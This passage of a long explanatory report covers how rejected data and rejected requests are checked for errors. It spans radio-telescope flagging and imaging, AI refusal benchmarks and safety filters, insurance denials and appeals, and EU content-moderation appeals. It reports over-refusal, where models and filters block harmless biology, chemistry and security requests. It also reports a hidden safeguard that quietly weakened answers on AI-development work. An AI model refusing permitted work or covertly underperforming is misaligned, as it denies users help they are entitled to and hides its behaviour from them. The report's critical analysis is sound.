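where v₁ and v₂ are the signals and the asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. Each visibility measures how strongly the sky's brightness varies on one scale in one direction. Pairs of distant dishes measure fine detail, and close pairs measure broad structure. An array of N dishes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,650 dishes produce about 1.36 million visibilities at a time in every frequency channel.

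Software turns the visibilities into an image in five steps:

1. Flagging drops visibilities that contain RFI or come from faulty dishes.
2. Calibration corrects for each dish's gain, the factor by which it changes the strength and timing of the signal.
3. Averaging and gridding add together visibilities that measure nearly the same scale and direction.
4. A Fourier transform converts the grid into a "dirty" image. No array measures every scale, so each point of light appears with a pattern of faint rings and streaks, called the point spread function.
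5. Deconvolution tries to remove these patterns. The standard method, CLEAN, finds the brightest point in the image, subtracts the pattern around it, records a source there and repeats.

If the observatory keeps only images, some mistakes in this process become permanent:

| Step | Possible error | Repair without the visibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Good data dropped | None |
| Flagging | Interference left in | Discard the affected image or channel |
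| Calibration | Everything too bright by the same factor | Rescale the image |
| Calibration | Errors that differ from dish to dish | Usually none |
| Averaging | Brief or narrow-band signals diluted | None |
| Fourier transform | None in principle | Not needed |
| Deconvolution | False or missing sources | Repeat it, if the dirty image and point spread function still exist |

Dropping good data at random does little harm. Losing 10% of the visibilities raises the noise by about 5%, because noise falls with the square root of the amount of data. Calibration errors are more troublesome, because astronomers work out which dishes were wrong, and by how much, by comparing the visibilities of different pairs of dishes, and gridding has already added those together.

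### The Deep Synoptic Array

The project replaced its planned 2,000 dishes with 1,650 larger ones and dropped the number from its old name, DSA-2000. *Optimal Pulsar Timing Array Strategies with the Deep Synoptic Array* (2026) describes the array as under construction. In *The DSA/Chronoscope fast radio burst survey* (2026), Connor, Shin and colleagues expect it to start operating in 2029.

*Data generation and products of the DSA-2000 radio camera* (Ravi, Hallinan and Kapp, 2025) explains why the array can't store its visibilities. The older design had about 2 million pairs of dishes and 12,359 frequency channels, and would have produced a new set of visibilities every 1.5 seconds, or at least a few tens of petabytes a day. The new design has about a third fewer pairs but would still produce too much data to store. The Deep Synoptic Array web page *Breakthrough Technology* puts the total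 at 20 exabytes (20,000 petabytes) a year, compared with about 1 petabyte of images. Even at $10 a terabyte, disks for one year of visibilities would cost $200 million, as much as the array's estimated construction cost reported in *A radio telescope array takes shape with private funds* (Scoles, 2025).

The array will instead work as what its designers call a radio camera. Its many dishes measure nearly every scale, so the dirty image should already be close to the true sky and need no deconvolution. Graphics processors will flag, calibrate and grid the visibilities as they arrive, and add them up for about 15 minutes before making the image.

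Hellbourg (2024), in *Flagging strategy for the DSA-2000*, proposes flagging with statistical tests rather than a learned model. One test takes a group of about 1,000 visibilities (M in the formula) that measure similar scales and calculates their spectral kurtosis:

SK = (M + 1)/(M − 1) × (M × S₂/S₁² − 1)

where S₁ is the sum of the squared magnitudes and S₂ the sum of their fourth powers. Ordinary noise gives a value near 1. Interference usually pushes it up or down, and if it crosses a threshold, the software sets the whole group to zero. It keeps a log of what it flagged, but not the values.

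Before the test, the software subtracts neighboring frequency channels from each other. Most astronomical signals look similar in both channels, so they largely cancel. A strong natural signal confined to one channel would not cancel, so the flagger might mistake it for interference. Hellbourg left the detection and false-alarm rates for later work.

### What the Square Kilometre Array keeps

According to *A year in the life of the SKA telescopes* (Sridhar, 2025), the SKA's two telescopes should begin regular operations with 307 antenna stations in Australia (SKA-Low) and 144 dishes in South Africa (SKA-Mid). Sridhar estimates that they will produce about 300 petabytes of finished data a year. Collier (2025), in *SKA Regional Centre Networking Requirements update*, expects the first real science data from SKA-Low in the first half of 2027, 25 petabytes of new data in 2029, and the 300-petabyte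 rate only in 2035. The SKA Observatory's web page *Handling a deluge of big data* gives a figure of over 700 petabytes a year but doesn't specify which stage of construction it refers to.

*SKAO Science Data Products* (Arumugam, Breen and colleagues, 2025) describes the observatory's policy. Astronomers choose the processing before the observation. The raw data then stay in a buffer, and the data products could take a couple of weeks to be ready. The observatory deletes the raw data once every planned program that needs them has finished. According to SKAO slides, the products must also pass a quality assessment before the raw data are deleted.

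The SKA will keep more than the DSA. Along with a cleaned image, it can store the list of sources that CLEAN subtracted, what was left after the subtraction, and the point spread function. With these, an astronomer can rebuild the dirty image and repeat the deconvolution. Projects can also ask for the grids from step 3, or for calibrated visibilities averaged in time and frequency. Arumugam and colleagues expect perhaps fewer than 1% of projects to receive raw visibilities.

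Large projects may get a trial run, in which the observatory would observe for a few hours, or up to a few percent of the project, and send the astronomers calibrated visibilities along with the images. They could then adjust the processing before the rest of the observations. The trial should expose a poor choice of settings, but it can't reveal a fault that develops later.

Some existing telescopes keep part of their measurements. *Australian Square Kilometre Array Pathfinder* (2021) describes an archive that leaves out full-resolution uncalibrated visibilities but keeps calibrated ones at lower frequency resolution. The Murchison Widefield Array (MWA), also in Australia, deletes old data from its archive in rounds. In the round described in *Deletion Round 2025-06 (Complete)* (2025), MWA staff nominated 8.5 petabytes for deletion and gave astronomers four weeks to comment. In the round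 described in *Deletion Round 2024-12 (Complete)* (2024), anyone who wanted to save a data set had to write to the director, giving its size and their reasons for keeping it.

### Flaggers that learn from older flaggers

Several groups have proposed neural networks for flagging. Training one requires examples of contaminated and clean data, and labeling millions of visibilities by hand would take too long, so researchers often use the flags that older software left in telescope archives.

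Those flags contain known errors. AOFlagger, a widely used program, examines each pair of dishes separately and flags runs of consecutive samples whose average exceeds a threshold. *Improved Modeling for Moving Sources of Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) compares it with two other methods on the same MWA observation. Interference from a moving source partly averages away on some pairs of dishes, so AOFlagger misses it there. In that observation, it never flagged every pair at the same time and frequency. Another program, SSINS, combines the pairs and is better at finding faint interference. But it first subtracts any signal that stays constant in time, so it misses constant interference, as *Novelty Detection on Radio Astronomy Data using Signatures* (2024) points out.

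A network trained on flags from older software can learn to make the same mistakes. *Learning to detect RFI in radio astronomy without seeing it* (Mesarcik, Boonstra and colleagues, 2022) reduces this dependence by training a model only on data that the older software did not flag. The model then flags whatever looks unfamiliar, as the anomaly-detection triggers at CMS do. But if the older software missed some faint interference, the model learns to treat it as normal. If the software wrongly flagged a kind of natural signal, that signal is missing from the training data, and the model may flag it too.

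The method improved two standard measures of accuracy by 4% on data from LOFAR, a European array, but missed more of the interference. It is meant to distinguish interference from all known astronomical signals, so the result is little evidence that it would handle unknown ones correctly.

Old flags are also a poor standard for testing new flaggers. Suppose 1,000 samples contain interference and the old software flagged 900 of them. A new flagger that correctly identified all 1,000 would appear to raise 100 false alarms, while a network that copied the old software exactly would get a perfect score.

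Synthetic data avoid this problem because researchers know where they put the interference. *MARS* (2026), a network for pulsar searches, trains on such data with an extra penalty for removing astronomical pulses. In tests, it preserved 96.4% of the energy of injected pulses when interference was present. Like other injection tests, these cover only what researchers can simulate.

### POLISH and the simulated sky

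POLISH is a neural network that predicts the true sky from a dirty image, at higher resolution. *Deep Radio Interferometric Imaging with POLISH* (2021) proposed it for the DSA because conventional deconvolution often goes back and forth between the image and the visibilities, which the array will not keep. The current plan for the radio camera doesn't require deconvolution, so POLISH would probably be an additional step. If the archive keeps the dirty images, astronomers could undo POLISH's mistakes.

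Wu, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *POLISH'ing the Sky*, present an improved version, POLISH++. They simulated 23 large images of the radio sky and blurred them with the DSA's expected point spread function. They trained the network on 18, which contained about 6 million detectable galaxies, and tested it on the other five. Their results imply the following for every 1,000 detectable sources:

| Method | Sources found | False sources | Typical brightness error (millijanskys per pixel) |
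|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | 222 | 393 | 0.3 |
| POLISH | 461 | 368 | 2.0 |
| POLISH++ | 614 | 114 | 3.2 |

POLISH++ found almost three times as many sources as CLEAN and far fewer false ones, but its brightness error was about ten times as large. Each method's brightness error was measured only on the sources it found, so the two errors cover different sets of sources. CLEAN was also at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues ran only the part of it that works on images, and that part broke down at faint levels. The test was likely harder for all the methods than real observing will be, because the DSA will probably subtract the brightest sources from the visibilities before it makes an image.

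Wu and colleagues also tested gravitational lenses, in which a massive object bends the light of a galaxy behind it so that several copies of the galaxy appear. A second network could recognize lenses with much smaller separations between these copies when it used POLISH++ images instead of CLEAN ones. The researchers made the lenses ten times brighter than normal to separate the effect of resolution from that of faintness, so the test doesn't show how many lenses the DSA would find. They set the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000. The survey should detect about 32,000 sources per square degree, about 30 of them lenses, so that rate would produce about as many false lenses as real ones.

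Wu and colleagues distorted the point spread function to imitate calibration errors, without retraining the network. Numerical accuracy fell as the distortion grew, but the images looked almost the same. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but it could also be a weakness. Bad calibration often leaves visible streaks in a dirty image, so astronomers can see that something is wrong. A network that produces a convincing image from bad data may hide those signs.

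None of these tests used real observations. The training and test images came from the same simulation, and the training images included lenses. A test on objects left out of the training would reveal more, as with the gravitational-wave denoisers.

### Errors discovered after deletion

Astronomers sometimes find a calibration error years later, as the CHIME team did with the pulsar it had mistaken for a burst. An image alone could not have confirmed that error. Keeping the measurements also lets astronomers apply new methods to them. *TABASCAL* (2025), for example, corrects visibilities for satellite interference instead of dropping them, but it can't be applied to an image. *Optimising the Processing and Storage of Visibilities using lossy compression* (2024) notes that observatories cannot reproduce their data and may need them for later analysis, and proposes compression to let them keep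 more.

The DSA's designers rely on preventing errors. They require each dish to point to within a sixtieth of a degree and to have a surface accurate to within a millimeter. *Optimising the DSA-2000* (Albert, 2024) describes simulations of the whole chain from sky to image, including pointing errors and dishes that sag under their own weight. The array will also repeat the same kind of observation, which makes faults easier to notice.

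Astronomers could also check the images against known sources. Scoles quotes the project's leader, Gregg Hallinan, as saying that all radio telescopes together have detected about 10 million sources so far. If these were spread evenly across the sky, a DSA image covering 10 square degrees would contain about 2,400 of them. Differences from the positions and brightness in earlier catalogs could reveal many calibration errors, even if astronomers could not repair them.

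If an image of an unchanging object turned out to be faulty, astronomers could use another image. The DSA plans to cover its sky 16 times in five years. *Prospects for GRB Afterglow Discovery* (2026) gives the noise in one pass as 2 microjanskys, so averaging all 16 reduces it to 2/√16 = 0.5 microjanskys. Leaving out one faulty image would raise the noise only to 2/√15, or about 0.52. The SKA will observe whatever its users propose, so it may not have a second image of the same patch of sky.

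Repeating an observation doesn't help if the error repeats too. A flagger that mistakes a narrow-band natural signal for interference will probably do so on all 16 passes. A small calibration error that is the same every time also survives averaging, and it matters more as the noise falls.

The designers' answer fails most clearly for one-off events. The DSA will return to a given patch of sky about every four months, and by then the radio glow of an explosion may have faded. If the only image of it was badly calibrated or flagged, nobody can measure it again. A calibration error can also create a false source in a single image. When that source is missing four months later, astronomers may be unable to tell whether it was a real explosion or an error.

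Both observatories will save raw antenna signals for some short events. The DSA plans to keep about 4 seconds around each likely fast radio burst, but only if its search recognizes the burst. SKA-Low will have a 15-minute buffer and SKA-Mid a one-minute buffer, and an alert from another observatory can also trigger saving the data in them. The first gravitational-wave notice for the 2017 neutron-star merger went out 27 minutes after the event, which would have been too late for either buffer.

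## AI refusals and automated denials: what is recorded about their errors

When a collider or a telescope deletes data, nobody outside the project notices. An AI refusal or an insurance denial affects a person, who may recognize a mistake and object to it. The operator may also have kept the request, so that somebody can look at it again. How much anyone learns about the errors depends on which of three things has happened:

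- An AI assistant declines a request and tells the user so.
- A separate safety filter blocks the request or the assistant's answer.
- A company rejects a person's claim, application or post, sometimes without saying whether software made the decision.

### Refusals written by the model

A written refusal is well documented because it appears in the conversation next to the request. People can check it only for as long as the company keeps the conversation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to accept 30 days of data retention to use Claude Fable 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026. But published error rates come mostly from test prompts rather than from people rereading conversations.

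Researchers call refusing a harmless request "over-refusal". It typically happens when the request resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

Early measurements of refusal errors mostly used two benchmarks, XSTest (2024), which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench (2025), which covers ten sensitive categories. Another language model usually grades the responses. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal.

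Some researchers combine both kinds of error in a single score. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses this formula for XSTest:

wrong rate = (250/450) × share of safe prompts refused + (200/450) × share of unsafe prompts answered

A model that makes 25 errors scores 5.6% whether they are all refusals of safe prompts or all answers to unsafe ones, so readers can't tell from the score how many refusals were wrongful.

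Recent models make few mistakes on these benchmarks, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic ones as close to saturated. Laboratories also test models with their own prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them when testers used it directly, and 0.34% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic gives it extra instructions. Those instructions also raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%.

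The rates are much higher on harder or more specialized requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes results for OR-Bench-Hard, a harder version of the older benchmark. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses questions from biological research, and *BioFirewall* (2026) has models screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Harmless requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
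| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's own set | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% by the model, 17.4% by a filter |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's own set | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Biological sequences | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology research questions | 91.7% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences at more than 60 times the rate at which it refused Anthropic's prompts. Part of the gap may come from safety filters, which Anthropic switched off for its own test. On OR-Bench-Hard, about three-quarters of Opus 5's refusals came from the filter rather than the model.

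The 91.7% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 harmless prompts. Each was tried five times, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the model and on how the prompts are framed. On the same 12 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the time, and in the *BioFirewall* test Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 6.6% of harmless sequences. One change of framing raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusals from 0.6% to 86.7% across all the *RefusalBench* prompts, including harmful ones.

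Researchers measuring something other than refusals must also decide how to count them. *BioFirewall* compares leaving refusals out of the calculation with counting each one as a judgment that the sequence is dangerous. Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83% of the toxins, so if refusals are left out, its score depends on the other 17%, which may be unusual. The choice of method changed the measured share of toxins detected by a factor of about ten.

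### Filters that block requests

A safety filter is a separate, usually smaller, AI system that checks the conversation. Anthropic runs such filters on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. The cybersecurity check has two stages, like the trigger at CMS. A simple probe examines the main model's internal activity in all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a trained language model. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. In most cases when it is, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Users see a notice that a filter intervened.

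Some of the errors are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" reduces the chance that a harmful request gets through, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Unlike the physicists, Anthropic considers wrongly accepting a request a worse error than wrongly rejecting one.

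The margin also makes error rates ambiguous. Anthropic's system card defines a false positive as a use that the filter "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude requests inside the margin. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts those requests as false positives. A filter could therefore have a low error rate under the first definition and a high one under the second.

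Anthropic's broadest figure from real use is that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, according to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. This measures only how often the filters acted. If 40 of 1,000 sessions contained a block and 30 of those blocks were mistakes, the filters would have wrongly interrupted 3% of all sessions, but 75% of the interrupted sessions would have been harmless. The published figure implies that fewer than 5% of all sessions were wrongly interrupted, but it puts no limit on the share of interrupted sessions that were harmless. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling had trouble with inputs as innocuous as "Hello". The Register asked Anthropic how often Fable refused requests and got no immediate answer.

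Some fields also have much higher error rates than the average over all users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's earlier paper on this kind of filter, found that the filter did not refuse a significant amount of ordinary traffic. But it wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level. Larger filters made fewer errors at the same level of resistance to attack, so the researchers attribute the errors mainly to the filter's limited ability.

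*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two outside tests of Fable 5 that show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions, while Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The Vals AI result is less surprising because Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

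In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter after experts commented on its rules. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new filter is correct about the requests it now allows, at least roughly 85% of the biology requests that the old filter blocked were harmless enough to answer. Anthropic still blocks professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology because others could misuse it, so some of the remaining 15% were probably harmless too.

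For cybersecurity, Anthropic sampled real sessions with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to identify the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic also sampled requests for help finding software vulnerabilities and graded them in the same way, using a method that protects users' privacy. Real sessions are better evidence than invented prompts, but the language model's labels were treated as correct, and it may misclassify the same harmless sessions as the filter. Neural networks that flag radio interference have the same problem when researchers test them against old flags.

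Anthropic has been more precise about how often its filters miss harmful requests than about how often they flag harmless ones. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new filter to stop it. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also said the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine programming, but not how much more often.

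### A safeguard that users could not see

For a short time, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. It limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them, instead of openly blocking those requests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card's disclosure of the safeguard. The Register reported that it affected about 0.03% of traffic.

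Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and have "very few false positives". The company may have been right, but users could not check. A programmer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it, and so had no reason to report a wrongful refusal.

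After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It would openly switch flagged requests to another model and give software developers a reason for each refusal. The company warned that the change would cause more false positives for a while. Users would be able to see these errors and report them.

### Medical care that insurers deny

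Insurance denials leave a different kind of record, because patients can appeal and US insurers have to publish some of the results. The most detailed figures cover Medicare Advantage, in which private companies insure people who qualify for Medicare. Medicare is the federal program mainly for people over 65. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before some kinds of treatment.

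KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full figures. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal.

The reversal rate of about four in five covers only the denials that people appealed. Nobody knows how many of the other 88.5% were wrong, and they may differ from the appealed ones, a problem known as selective labels. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But some very sick people may have strong cases and lack the energy to appeal.

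The figures can still give limits. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the unknown share of the other denials that were wrong. If the appeal decisions are all correct, then

share of denials that were wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Of every 1,000 denials, 115 were appealed. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. The share of denials that were wrong was therefore between 9.3%, if the 885 that nobody appealed were all correct, and 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

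The two limits are 88.5 percentage points apart because nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials. A higher reversal rate would raise both limits equally, leaving the range just as wide. Only more appeals, or a separate check of the denials that nobody appealed, can narrow it.

The same calculation works for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers skilled nursing facilities. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. Both use decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings their figures together.

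| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as those over long-term care hospitals, but the lower limits on the two error rates are only 4 percentage points apart. Either kind of care could therefore have the higher error rate.

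Even the lower limits are valid only if every denial that insurers reversed was wrong. KFF points out that some original requests may have lacked the necessary paperwork, in which case the insurer might have been right to deny them. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to give in, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts their public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may also find it easier to grant them.

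A denial can harm the patient whether or not it is overturned. In the inspector general's data, an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average. A successful appeal can't recover that time, just as the late alert for the 2017 neutron-star merger couldn't recover the time already lost.

### A random sample of denials

The inspector general has also examined denials without waiting for appeals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* describes a random sample of decisions that 15 of the largest insurers made in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read the case files, and doctors examined the medical records for some of them. They found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. According to Mondaq, the final sample included 247 prior authorization denials, which gives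 a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if they are treated as a simple random sample.

The 13% error rate suggested by the sample is far below the reversal rate on appeal, which was also over 80% in 2019. Both figures could be right. People appealed 7.5% of denials that year, so for every 1,000 denials there were 75 appeals and at least 60 reversals. If 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, as the sample suggests, then at most 70 of the 925 unappealed denials were wrong, which is less than 8%.

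That breakdown is rough because the two sources define a wrong denial differently. The inspector general's reviewers asked whether a request met Medicare's rules, while an insurer may reverse a denial for other reasons. Still, the breakdown suggests that the reversal rate on appeal is much higher than the overall error rate, and that appeals may still miss about half of the wrong denials. This information comes from a sample of a few hundred cases in a system that makes millions of denials a year.

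The audit also found that 18% of denied payment requests, as opposed to prior authorization requests, met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own. Most of these denials happened because a person overlooked something during a manual review or because the insurer had not programmed or updated its system correctly. The system errors were ordinary software faults in 2019, so they provide little evidence about the AI systems that insurers use now.

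### Newer figures with less information

From 2026, federal rules require insurers in several programs to publish their results from the previous year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the figures for 2025 from the largest insurers:

| Program | Standard requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
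| Medicaid managed care (for people with low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace (individual plans) | 18% | 43% |

The rules require percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate limits like those for 2024. The lower limit would be 3.4% if patients appealed 5% of the Medicare Advantage denials, and 13.4% if they appealed 20%. An insurer that reports that no appeals succeeded doesn't have to say whether it received any.

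Different reversal rates don't necessarily mean different error rates. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no automatic outside review of the denials they uphold. HHS OIG has suggested that this may partly explain why they reverse fewer denials.

None of these figures separates decisions by software from decisions by people. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. The inspector general has also recommended that the government collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, but the government has not yet done so.

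Some indirect evidence comes from Axios (2024), which reports a Senate committee's finding that denial rates at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, rose each year while the company was introducing automated processes. The automation may have caused the rise, but the company could also have changed its coverage criteria or received different requests.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

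The best-known dispute over automated denials concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. In November 2023 the families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies used the AI program to deny coverage for medical care in violation of the plaintiffs' insurance agreements. Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that they also allege the program overrode doctors' decisions.

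UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services division, told Becker's that the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

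The two accounts could both be partly true if employees made the decisions but had little freedom to depart from the program's estimate. The news organization STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the program predicted, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says that STAT based this on internal documents. If the goal existed and managers enforced it, it would have left almost no room for human judgment, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. The evidence for the goal is a press report, not a court finding.

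The court has so far ruled mainly on procedure. In February 2025 a judge allowed some of the claims to proceed. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge fully or partly granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests. UnitedHealth then asked for more time, saying that some of the records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Unlike the data a collider's trigger discards, the evidence about these old decisions still exists, and a court can order the company to produce it.

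In May the court set a new September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert statements on whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), from 17 August, shows that the two sides were still arguing about the possible damages and whether UnitedHealth could add a defense. The court had not decided whether the use of nH Predict had led to wrongful denials of care.

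The inspector general also reported that naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

A faulty program could have produced these numbers, but they don't establish that one did. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says that naviHealth uses an algorithm. The inspector general compared companies, not how they made decisions, and raised concerns about contractors' training and oversight. The overall reversal rate was also 95%, so naviHealth's was hardly unusual. The figures are about whether patients could enter a facility, whereas STAT's report was about how long they could stay.

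### Content moderation in the European Union

Social media platforms reject far more than insurers do, and a European law, the Digital Services Act, requires them to report these decisions publicly. When a platform removes or restricts a user's content, it submits a statement of reasons to a central database that gives the grounds for the decision and explains how the platform reached it. Platforms also publish regular summaries. Users can complain to the platform, which then reviews its own decision.

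In the first half of 2025, platforms made almost all their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions under the law and that platforms reversed 30% of them, nearly 50 million. Maynard calculated from the most recent reports that large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they ruled on in the second half of 2025. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes, so the true rate could be quite different.

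If platforms reverse only wrong decisions, as assumed earlier, the 50 million reversals mean there were at least 50 million mistakes. Calculating limits on the error rate would also require the total number of decisions that users could have appealed. The reversal rates combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they can't be used to tell which kind is more often wrong.

Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it accepts cases about removed content and suspended accounts only if the platform acted within the last six months.

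Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content it needs for an independent review. When a platform sends nothing, the centre can rule in the user's favor by default.

Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three-quarters of the centre's decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platform. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes defaults, which were decided without examining the case. Suppose that 76 of 100 decisions went against the platform and 52 of those were defaults. Reviewers would have examined only the other 48 cases and disagreed with the platform in 24, or half of them. For the 52 defaults, nobody outside the platform would know whether the original decision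 was right.

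## How rejected data can be checked, and what each check misses

Nobody can appeal on behalf of a deleted collision, so physicists and astronomers have to look for wrongful rejections themselves. They have seven main ways of doing so, and each one depends on an assumption:

| Check | Assumption | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejects | Errors are common enough to turn up, and reviewers recognize them | US inspectors found that 13% of a sample of insurance denials were wrong | The CMS zero-bias sample held too few energetic forward particles to expose prefiring |
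| Independent second decider | The two deciders miss different cases | CHIME/Slow found two bursts that CHIME's standard search had missed | Tag-and-probe could not detect prefiring, which removed both muons together |
| Injection | Synthetic cases resemble real ones and pass through every step | CHIME's injections showed that it was losing wide bursts | Mergers added by computer could not reveal a witness channel that picks up the signal |
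| Exact software emulation | The design and the inputs are correct | CMS matched its anomaly-detection circuits to software bit for bit | An emulator that receives mistimed energies repeats the hardware's mistake |
| Rate monitoring | An error changes the rate | ATLAS confirmed that GELATO's rate followed the luminosity | Prefiring replaced one accepted crossing with its neighbor |
| Delayed deletion | Somebody notices the error in time | Analysts recovered the 2017 merger from stored Livingston data | CMS took about two years to recognize prefiring, while LHCb's buffer holds about 80 hours of collisions |
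| Small record of everything | The record includes whatever distinguishes the wanted case | Level-1 results from neighboring crossings let CMS measure prefiring | CHIME's short descriptions cannot confirm that a rejected candidate was a burst |

### What a random sample can show

Suppose reviewers examine N randomly chosen rejects and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

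(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. If 1,000 checked rejects include no errors, for example, the error rate is probably below 0.3%.

The upper limit on the error rate depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of rejects, so random sampling takes little work when errors are common. If the inspectors had found no errors in their sample of 247 insurance denials, for example, the upper limit would have been 1.2%.

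At a collider, a tiny error rate can still mean many lost events. The LHC makes a Higgs boson about once a second, among 40 million crossings. Physicists would need to record about 3 × 40 million = 120 million random crossings for a 95% chance of catching at least one such event. If they recorded 100 crossings a second, that would take two weeks of beam. The zero-bias trigger at ATLAS recorded only about 10 a second in 2022, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance*, so it would need 20 weeks.

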